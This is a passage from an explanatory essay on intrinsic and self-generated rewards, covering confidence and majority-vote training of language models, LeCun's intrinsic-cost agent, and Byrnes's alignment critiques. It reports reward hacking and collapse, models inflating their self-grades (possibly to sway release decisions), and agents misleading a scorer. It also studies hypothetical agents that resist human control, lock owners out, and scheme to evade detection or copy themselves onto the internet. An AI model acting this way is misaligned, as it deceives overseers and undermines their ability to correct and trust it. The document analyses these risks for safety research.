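Here $n_k$ is the size of the error $k$ steps after the action, $K$ is the number of steps considered, and $\bar{n}$ is the average error from the second step to the last. The first term rewards errors that shrink, the second penalises errors that last, and the third adds a penalty for errors that grow. If the errors over three steps are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is about 0.95, but in the opposite order it is about −1.97. The agent subtracts the score for doing nothing in the same situation. A second network learns to predict the result, which serves as the reward.

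The formula is a built-in rule that includes nothing about any particular task. Li tested the agent on two standard exercises, Cart Pole and Taxi, with the usual reward hidden. In Taxi, the agent has to deliver a passenger.

| Source of the agent's reward | Cart Pole score | Taxi score |
|---|---|---|
| Li's internal evaluator | 243.2 | 7.2 |
| Prediction error | 80.8 | −1,263 |
| Novelty (random network distillation) | 62.0 | −1,283 |
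| No reward | 9.3 | −772 |

Li's agent delivered the passenger in 99.9 per cent of Taxi episodes. Its success rate on Cart Pole was about 55 per cent and varied a lot between runs. Both figures are averages over 30 training runs.

A rule favouring recovery could plausibly help to balance a pole, since a falling pole may produce growing errors. The Taxi result is harder to understand, because nothing in the formula refers to passengers. Li gives the formula for a separate set of tests. For Cart Pole and Taxi, Li says only that the agent built its evidence from observations and could use facts decoded from them. It is therefore unclear how much of the success in Taxi comes from the formula.

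The tests that did use the formula took place in a set of small artificial worlds. The agent could take medicine, eat chilli, take an anaesthetic or do nothing. A two-by-two visual pattern determined whether the medicine and the chilli would help or harm, but the immediate pain was the same either way. The anaesthetic reduced pain at once but had bad consequences later. Agents trained with the formula chose the best action 89.7 per cent of the time and never took the anaesthetic. Agents rewarded for immediate reductions in their errors chose the best action 9.8 per cent of the time and took the anaesthetic 55 per cent of the time. Evidently, agents trained with a rule that covers several future steps can avoid some kinds of false relief that agents trained with a one-step rule choose.

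Li also changed the weights in the formula. With other weights that still rewarded recovery and penalised lasting errors, 92 to 94 per cent of the agent's top choices stayed the same. Reversing the sign changed all of them, as expected, because multiplying every score by −1 turns the best action into the worst. The agent's choices therefore depend heavily on the designer's initial decision that recovery is good. The agent learns which actions lead to recovery, but it cannot learn that recovery was the wrong thing to value.

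Li's paper is a single-author preprint with no known independent replication. Its tests also omit an obvious way to exploit the formula. Suppose a robot has a remote control that makes a television flash one random picture and then go dark. The robot cannot predict the picture but can easily predict the dark screen, so its prediction errors are 1, 0 and 0. The formula gives this a score of 1.35, while doing nothing in a quiet room scores 0. Practice would not improve the robot's predictions of the picture, so it could keep pressing the remote and score 1.35 every time.

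## Language models trained on their own judgments

Li's agent calculates its reward from its own prediction errors. Researchers have tried something similar with language models, which can judge text and assign a probability to every word they write. In one method, people write down principles, and a model scores answers against them to produce the reward. In the other, which researchers call internal feedback, a formula calculates the reward from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without right answers or a judge.

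In both cases the policy is the language model. The prompt is the state, and the model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### Rules written in words

Anthropic introduced constitutional training in 2022 to make a model harmless without asking people to label large numbers of harmful answers. The method had two stages:

1. A model that had already learned to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers showed it a short written principle, asked it to criticise its answer by that principle, and then asked it to rewrite the answer. They trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers.
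2. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A judging model read both, along with a principle, and indicated which was better. The researchers trained another model to predict these verdicts, and its score became the reward for reinforcement learning.

People still judged which answers were helpful, so the written principles replaced only the human labels for harm. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) lists the method among several in which models evaluate themselves.

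In 2024 researchers at Meta and New York University introduced self-rewarding language models. Their model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them against a written list of criteria. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like the best one and less likely to write ones like the worst. The updated model wrote and scored the next batch, so each round of training also changed how the model scored answers.

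Laboratories now use much longer texts. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons for its guidance, and the company says Claude uses the document to generate training data and rank possible answers. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, a judging model reads the relevant safety rules and scores answers by them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had its Kimi K2 model (2025) rank its own answers by written criteria, and used tasks with checkable answers to keep improving the model's judgement.

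These texts resemble built-in rules because they apply to many tasks. By Barto and Şimşek's definition, a principle such as "prefer the more honest answer" is closer to an intrinsic reward than to an extrinsic one. But people write the principles, so they still have to specify the behaviour they want, in sentences instead of numbers.

A sentence also produces no reward until a model applies it. The reward function is really the text and the judge together:

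$$r = J_\phi(\text{text}, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\phi$ stands for the judge's parameters. If the designer freezes $\phi$, the rule is fixed, although nobody can tell exactly what it rewards by reading the text. In a self-rewarding model, $\phi$ is the same set of parameters that training adjusts. Suppose the text lists conciseness as a criterion, and the first round trains the model to write and prefer shorter answers. In the second round, an answer may have to be shorter still to count as concise, although the text is the same.

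### Confidence as a reward

Internal feedback looks more like a built-in rule, because the formula stays fixed and doesn't describe any task. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed a method called Intuitor that rewards a model for being confident. At each position $t$ in a response, the model gives every token $j$ in its vocabulary $V$ a probability $p_t(j)$. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely:

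$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} D_{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|} \sum_{t} \sum_{j} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(j)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Another reward uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty that also appears in the formula for empowerment:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} H(p_t)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and the response has one position. With natural logarithms, the two rewards are:

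| Probabilities of the two tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | −0.06 |

The negative entropy and self-certainty rewards both rise as the model becomes surer of its next token. Negative entropy can't go above zero, but self-certainty grows without limit as the probability of a less likely token approaches zero.

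Neither formula uses the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues rely on the observation that language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, and that higher confidence often accompanies correct answers. This is a claim about existing models, and training on the reward could make it false.

Intuitor uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the average become more likely, even if all the answers are poor. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original version.

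### Agreement as a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, rewarded agreement instead. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, has the model answer a problem many times and treats the most common answer, $\hat{a}$, as if it were correct:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is } \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training a language model on its own judgments works well if its errors are scattered and the right answer comes up most often, but badly if the model keeps making the same mistake.

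Suppose a model answers a problem ten times. Six of its answers are 12, which is wrong, three are 15, which is right, and one is 20. The six answers of 12 receive a reward of 1 because they are the most common, and the other four receive 0. GRPO then scores each answer relative to the group, giving about +0.82 to each 12 and about −1.22 to each 15. Training therefore makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer and less likely to give the right one.

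He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If $p$ is the leading answer's share, and training continued to the optimum for the current reward, the new share would be

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

The constant $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With $\beta = 1$, the example develops like this:

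| Round | Share of the wrong answer, 12 | Share of the right answer, 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 2.4% |

The average reward equals the most common answer's share, so it rises from 0.6 to 0.97 while the model gets worse at the problem. In practice, each update moves the model only part of the way to the optimum, so the change takes longer.

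Zuo and colleagues argue that the reward can be useful even when the vote is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, the vote picked the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, but 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6 per cent of them. Most of the others were also wrong and correctly received zero.

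That 92 per cent overstates the quality of the signal. If 16 of 100 responses agree on a wrong answer, 5 are right and 79 give various other wrong answers, the 79 correctly get no reward, but the 16 are rewarded and the 5 right responses are not. Training on that problem still favours the wrong answer. Scattered errors limit the damage mainly because the right answer can more easily overtake a wrong one later if the wrong one has only a small share of the responses.

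*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that a vote keeps only the most common answer, so a 51 to 49 split and a unanimous result produce the same label.

### The early results

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the same problems used to test it, without giving it the answers. For each problem, the model generated 64 responses for the vote and was trained on 32 of them. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. MATH-500 is a set of school competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

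| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains on mathematics are large, but one test has only 30 problems, and the first model's improvement there amounts to about eight more solved. For that model on MATH-500, training on the majority vote worked nearly as well as training on the real answers. In another test, a smaller model's single attempts after training scored more than 20 percentage points higher than its majority vote had before training, so the model learned more than to repeat its original consensus.

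Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems, and tested on other problems. Starting from Qwen2.5-3B each time, they compared self-certainty with majority vote and with ordinary training on right answers. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems. LiveCodeBench tests how well a model writes programs, and CRUXEval tests how well it predicts a program's output.

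| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Right answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics, which the model had been trained on, but clearly better on programming, which was not part of this training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole response instead of only its final answer.

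### What the models learned

Some of these models could not present an answer properly before training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model in Zhao and colleagues' study, at first produced repetitive text and solved 0.2 per cent of the primary-school problems. After training on self-certainty, it solved 71.1 per cent. A few thousand problems without answers can't have taught it that much arithmetic, so it must already have had most of the ability.

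Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated the two effects. They trained three models on confidence rewards and checked whether each response to MATH-500 had the right answer and whether it was in the required format. For Qwen2.5-3B, the counts were:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
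| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A normal test counts only the first column, so it would show an improvement of 28 problems by step 20. But the total number of right answers hardly changed, and by step 40 it had fallen by 30. (The paper's text gives 235 right answers at step 40, but the counts in its own table add up to 261.)

Training on majority votes produced similar evidence. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems and 22.3 per cent of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. Training raised these figures to 71.2 and 39.2 per cent, and the average response to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so learning to finish sooner may account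 for part of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues found that performance usually rose for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes to below where it started. They link the decline to less frequent use of words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a further step in an argument. A model tends to be uncertain at these points, so rewarding low uncertainty discourages such words. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. This fits the idea that the model stopped reconsidering its first attempt, but the researchers did not vary the use of these words separately to test whether it affected accuracy.

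Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little from confidence rewards. Zhang and colleagues investigated this by blending the parameters of a base model, which has not had such training, with those of its instruction-tuned version. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved, while those at 0.436 or below hardly did. Majority vote seems less limited by instruction tuning, since it improved several instruction-tuned models in Zuo and colleagues' tests.

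### When training collapses

The worst failure may not appear in a short training run. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. Its peak accuracy was about double the original model's with all three training sets, and with two of them it matched the accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

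The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose as usual, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. By the end, the model was writing nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

A model that answers 7 to every question gets the highest possible reward, because every vote is unanimous and every response earns 1. The model doesn't have to tamper with the formula, which rewards agreement among its answers. This reward is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, and in this case the model did hack it.

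Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find by checking accuracy on a labelled sample of 1 per cent of the problems.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels throughout. Training stayed stable and did about as well.
- They used only the easiest third of the problems, which put off the collapse for at least three passes through the data. Choosing problems with the strongest agreement worked without any right answers.

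The second remedy suggests that much of the danger comes from updating the standard. With fresh votes, the formula stays fixed, but its only input comes from the model being trained. A young finch would have the same problem if he kept replacing his memory of the tutor's song with his own latest attempt, because he would soon hear a perfect match whatever he sang. Fixed labels remove this loop but keep the errors in the original votes.

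He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problem set with five internal rewards, tuning four settings for each. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Zuo, who had presented majority voting in 2025 as a way to reduce reward hacking, co-led this study.

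How a model failed depended on the reward formula. One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. The entropy rewards favor low average entropy per token, which a model can achieve by padding. Ten tokens with an entropy of 1 have an average of 1, but adding 90 repeated tokens that the model can predict perfectly reduces the average to 0.1, so models trained on these rewards filled their responses with repetition. Models trained with self-certainty or majority vote declined more slowly.

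### Sharpening

He and colleagues attribute both the gains and the failures to what they call sharpening, in which internal rewards amplify the answers a model already favours. The model therefore improves when those answers are mostly right and gets worse when they are mostly wrong. For majority vote, they prove that the leading answer's share approaches 100 per cent, assuming that the same answer stays in the lead and that every update increases its share. They extend the argument to the other internal rewards.

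The model was also trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, the most likely answer switched between right and wrong.

Training on one problem must also change the answers to others. If it only sharpened the answers to each problem separately, the leading answer to each would never change, and accuracy would end up equal to that of the model's first majority vote. But the smaller model in Zuo and colleagues' test finished more than 20 points above its first vote, and the DAPO models finished far below theirs.

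He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, for which its highest-scoring response was usually wrong. Training strengthened those errors, but the model also began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. In another test, nearly all the votes on 32 training problems were wrong, and the model still improved on two competition papers. A model can evidently learn wrong answers to a few problems and still get better at others.

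With the number of updates held at 600, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. The outcomes for 32 problems and for 512 each held in all three repeat runs. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. Shafayat et al. add that once a model answers a small set consistently, every response gets the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce. With thousands of problems, training always has a new one on which to push the model towards agreement, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes an easy solution.

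*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines this spread between problems in simpler neural networks. It attributes collapse to coupling, where an update on one task pushes the answers to other tasks in a shared direction. In a plain network with strong coupling, collapse was more likely when there were more training problems and when the network's initial answers were more uncertain. The theory assumes constant coupling, but the coupling changed during training, which caused some of the theory's wrong predictions.

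Zhang and colleagues found that models with more initial entropy, or uncertainty, gained more from confidence rewards. He and colleagues found that base models, which have more entropy, collapsed sooner than their fine-tuned counterparts when trained with majority vote. Both can be true, because a model with scattered answers has more room to improve at first by becoming consistent, but it can also settle more easily on a false answer.

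The time to collapse may at least be useful as a measurement. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority vote also gained more from later training on right answers. Calculating the time to collapse requires the right answers, because He and colleagues define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards match the true ones. They nevertheless say that the test needs no right answers.

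### Bringing in other evidence

Several proposals from 2026 try to detect or delay the failure. *Two is better than one* (2026) attributes it to uncontrolled reduction of entropy and combines a reward for the answer, a reward for the whole response and a control on entropy. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the share of the leading answer and how often the lead changes. These two measures can reveal an unstable vote, but if 60 per cent of responses always agree on 12, both measures are the same whether 12 is right or wrong.

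Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, which can overturn a popular error. Similarly, He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from programs, proof checkers and large collections of text. A calculator doesn't become less accurate as the model that uses it changes. But someone must again supply a check suited to the task.

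He and colleagues also had models check their own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model proposed a solution, then judged whether it was correct, and that judgment set the reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. They then recovered, and real performance kept rising well above what the entropy reward achieved. The base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

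### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested tasks on which a model's verdict is less reliable. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do single-digit arithmetic, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
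|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the Selfgrade condition, the model first wrote an answer, then graded it between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the probabilities of both, so the grade was an action that could earn reward. Africa and Ting prove that always giving the top grade is the best policy in this setup. For example, if an honest answer can earn at most 0.8, a grade of 1 earns at least 0.2 more, and the model can give it every time.

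The models graded their own work higher than the outside scores did. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05. The outside score in the Control condition was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average outside score. Inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. They suggest that it is worse on ambiguous tasks because an honest attempt is less certain to be rewarded.

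Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward. But correct answers in this condition were rewarded only through the grade, so Mistral may have just kept an ability it already had.

When the self-grade didn't set the reward, inflation on arithmetic and film reviews was close to zero or negative. On summaries it fell to about 0.55. Africa and Ting interpret the remaining gap as overconfidence, but some of it may come from the outside score, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can therefore get a low score. If a model grades such a summary 0.75 and its ROUGE score is 0.20, the difference counts as inflation of 0.55. The Honest condition also removed the reward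 for inflating grades without rewarding accurate grading.

The two conditions used the same grading prompt, so the extra inflation in the Selfgrade condition most likely comes from letting the grade set the reward. Africa and Ting don't report how many times they repeated each run, and both models are small by current standards. They also warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for a model that understands how people will use its grades. Such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether its developer releases it, which their experiment could not test.

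## Arguments over whether built-in rules could give an AI safe motives

Africa and Ting's small models could do little harm by inflating their grades, but an AI system that makes long-term plans and acts on its own could do far more. Some researchers want such a system to get its motives from fixed internal rules, much as animals do. Nobody has built one that could settle whether this would be safe, so both sides rely largely on argument.

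### LeCun's unchangeable cost

One of the best-known proposals of this kind is Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which sketches an agent driven by intrinsic objectives instead of external rewards. The agent has a world model that predicts the results of a series of actions, and a cost module that rates each predicted state by the "discomfort" it would bring. The agent looks for the series with the least total discomfort, takes the first action or two, and plans again.

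The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

Each $IC_i$ is an intrinsic cost, which the designer writes and training cannot change, so it is a built-in rule with the sign reversed. LeCun suggests costs for low energy, physical overload, dangerous heat and the pain of nearby humans. Human company and praise would make the agent more comfortable. Each $TC_j$ is part of a trainable critic, a value function that predicts future intrinsic costs. The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ set how much each term counts.

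The critic learns from the agent's memory. It takes an earlier state, predicts the intrinsic cost some steps later, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error:

$$\big( IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \big)^2$$

If a low battery far from the dock led to a cost of 0.8 ten steps later, the critic learns to predict a cost of about 0.8 for that situation. The agent can then avoid it without simulating all ten steps.

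*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) points out that LeCun's agent, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, already has the cost function, so it can calculate the cost of a predicted state without acting first. Like the robot that recharged instead of jamming its gauge, it applies its current rule to the states it expects, so it too depends on an accurate model.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the agent's behaviour cannot collapse or drift in a bad direction. He also argues that an objective is easier to write than a complete set of behaviours, and lets the agent cope better with surprises by finding new ways to meet it.

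In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" so that they would protect people as a mother protects her baby (Fortune, 2025). LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that he wants systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to hardwired guardrails. He considers submission to humans and empathy the essential guardrails. The Decoder also lists simpler rules he suggested, such as not running people over.

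### Guardrails as costs or as limits

In the 2022 formula, a guardrail is one cost among several, so a large enough reduction in the other costs can outweigh it. Suppose a robot's formula assigns a cost of 3 to delivering a tray late and 2 to rushing past a toddler, each with a weight of 1. The robot will rush. If the weight on rushing is 2, its weighted cost is 4 and the robot will wait.

A module called the configurator sets these weights for each task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train it as an unsolved part of the design. Because the formula sets no minimum weight, a trained configurator could reduce the weight on the cost term for rushing to zero, even if the term itself stayed exactly as the designer wrote it.

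A strict limit would avoid this problem, because the robot would reject any plan that broke it, however much the plan saved. But almost every trip across a room carries a tiny chance of knocking someone over, so a robot that accepted no risk would almost never move. The designer therefore has to choose an acceptable level of risk, and the robot has to estimate the risk with a learned model.

The inputs to the intrinsic cost can also change, because the cost is computed from the agent's learned description of the world, which changes as the agent learns. A number that used to mean "person nearby" may come to mean something else. Everitt and colleagues found the same problem with rewards computed from an agent's beliefs. The designer could freeze that part of the description, but then the robot could not learn to recognise people it currently misses.

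### Needs that conflict with human control

Steve Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks several of LeCun's proposed costs would make an agent harder to control. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he gives the example of hunger. A robot that needs charging and realises people might refuse to recharge it has a reason to charm them or to put itself where it can recharge without permission. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, in which very different goals all give an agent reasons to keep running, gain resources and prevent changes to its goals.

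Bounded needs weaken this incentive but do not remove it. If the robot's drive can never exceed 1, then by the return formula for drive reduction, a future without any charge would lower its return by at most 1 over an endless life. If the robot sees a 10 per cent chance of that future, it will accept other losses of up to 0.1, but no more, to eliminate the risk. It would therefore lock its owner out of the charging cupboard if doing so lowered its return by only 0.01.

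One reply Byrnes considers is to leave hunger, pain and curiosity out of the agent. He answers that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. Another reply is that people have all three drives and can still be excellent colleagues. Byrnes attributes this to their other motives, such as kindness and friendship, which a designer would have to build into the agent.

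LeCun's paper covers such social motives in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people rate video frames for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and the designer then freezes the network and makes it part of the intrinsic cost. A robot could keep this cost very low by strapping people into beds and giving them drugs until they thanked it.

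The agent could also exploit errors in the network. Byrnes imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and discovers a visual texture to which the network gives an absurdly good score. Because the network is frozen, it can never learn that the texture is meaningless. The critic is another source of error because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything the agent has experienced. A search for the plan with the lowest predicted cost will tend to find plans whose cost the critic underestimates.

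Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may have had something better in mind, and the objection shows only that one obvious version is unsafe. But listing "empathy" as a guardrail only names an unsolved problem until someone writes the function.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan accordingly. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) quotes him as saying the results will not arrive next year. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jet aircraft. *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026) reports that he also said AI advances gradually across many fields. Gradual progress would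 give engineers time to fix a bad intrinsic cost if its faults appeared while they could still change it.

### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes's account of the brain resembles LeCun's design. One part, which includes the cortex, learns about the world and makes plans. A steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that AI researchers who study the brain almost entirely ignore the steering part, though it supplies the reward function.

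The two parts have to communicate because the steering part has no information about most of what people think about. When someone considers walking to a bakery, learned predictors translate the thought into terms the steering part can use, such as "sweet taste likely" and "pain unlikely", and the steering part helps to accept or reject the plan. If the person goes and eats a cake there, the actual taste corrects the predictors. One predictor estimates how good the plan is overall and so acts as the value function.

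This picture leads Byrnes to divide reward functions by what they read. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Others also depend on what the agent is thinking. If $z$ stands for the activity inside the agent's learned model, the two kinds are

$$r = R(s, a, s') \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = R(s, a, s', z)$$

The two kinds of reward can be called, more simply, behaviour-only and thought-reading. Rewards for winning at chess or balancing a pole are behaviour-only. The cleaning robot's need for charge is also behaviour-only, even though the robot computes it on board, because a battery is part of the physical world. Curiosity rewards are thought-reading because they depend on the agent's own predictions.

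A built-in rule is not safe just because it is based on the agent's thoughts. The confidence rewards that ruined some language models were also calculated from the models' internal probabilities. Byrnes himself says that curiosity makes the safety problem harder, because an agent may satisfy it at the expense of everything people care about.

### Learning not to get caught

In 2025 Byrnes argued that rewarding an AI only for its behaviour will eventually lead to scheming, in which the AI pretends to be cooperative while looking for chances to do serious harm, such as seizing power. His argument mainly concerns future agents that learn by reinforcement throughout their lives and can make original plans, as people can. He extends it to language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning instead of imitation of human text.

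He starts by arguing that a reward function can't punish an undetected lie, so "negative reward for lying" is in practice the same as "negative reward for getting caught lying". He adds that detection will never be perfect, and that an agent has to break rules sometimes to learn from the punishment.

Suppose a household robot breaks a plate. It gets a reward of 1 if it hides the pieces without being caught, 0 if it confesses, and −5 if someone catches it hiding them. It gets caught 90 per cent of the time in the kitchen but 10 per cent in the hallway.

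| Penalty if caught | Average reward for hiding, kitchen | Average reward for hiding, hallway | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.4 | +0.4 | Confess only in the kitchen |
| 20 | −17.9 | −1.1 | Confess in both |

With the larger penalty, the robot does better by being honest in both rooms. But it would still do better by hiding the pieces anywhere its chance of getting caught is below 1 in 21, about 4.8 per cent. A designer can keep raising the penalty, but no finite penalty works where the robot has no chance of getting caught.

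Byrnes concludes that training will favour "follow the rules unless you can get away with it". One objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler and therefore easier to learn. He replies that reinforcement learners already learn exceptions that affect their reward. In Pac-Man, for example, they can learn that ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

Byrnes expects a capable agent that has learned to value undetected rule-breaking to go beyond small deceptions and want to secretly copy itself onto the internet. The copy would be a powerful ally outside the laboratory, and could help with almost any goal by earning money, running experiments or putting pressure on staff. His claim is about what the agent would do if it were sure of not getting caught, and he accepts that it may never be sure.

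This last step is the weakest. Hiding plates and seizing power may both earn reward, but training does not necessarily produce every strategy that would. Byrnes concedes that this part of his argument is not airtight. If Turner is right that reward strengthens only the computations that actually led to it, what the agent learns also depends on which deceptions it got away with. A robot that has confessed successfully many times and hidden only a few plates might learn to hide plates in hallways without learning to deceive more broadly.

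### Objections to the scheming argument

Designers could set traps by offering the agent what looks like a safe chance to misbehave and punishing it if it does. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. The prisoner has learned only which attempts fail, and would still leave if the guards disappeared and the gate stood open. The comparison assumes that the agent wanted to escape before the punishments began, but training can also shape what an agent wants from the start.

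Another suggestion is to use AI assistants to supervise the agent, and to improve them as the agent improves. A critic of Byrnes's essay pointed out that such assistants only need to be good enough that the agent cannot exploit them systematically. In the example of the plate, they would have to keep the chance of detection above 4.8 per cent everywhere. Byrnes rewrote this part of his essay in response. He now grants that assistants might stop an agent from sliding gradually into worse deception, but still thinks the agent would learn to value not getting caught.

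The same critic argued that training rewards actions only over some limited time, so it should not reinforce slow schemes for gaining power. Byrnes replied that people plan much further ahead than any period over which they have received rewards, giving the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. His reply is fair for agents that plan with learned concepts, but it applies less to systems trained only on short, closed tasks.

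Most existing language models seem to follow instructions reasonably well. Byrnes attributes this to their training on human text and the limited role of reinforcement learning in their abilities. He expects this protection to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents tried to mislead a scorer. This may fit the early steps of his argument, but it was far from a lasting plan to gain power.

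### Human social instincts as a template

In *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes says thought-reading rewards are "our only hope" for aligning such systems. His main reason for hope is that people are sometimes kind and honest when nobody is watching, which he suspects comes from innate drives that respond to thoughts.

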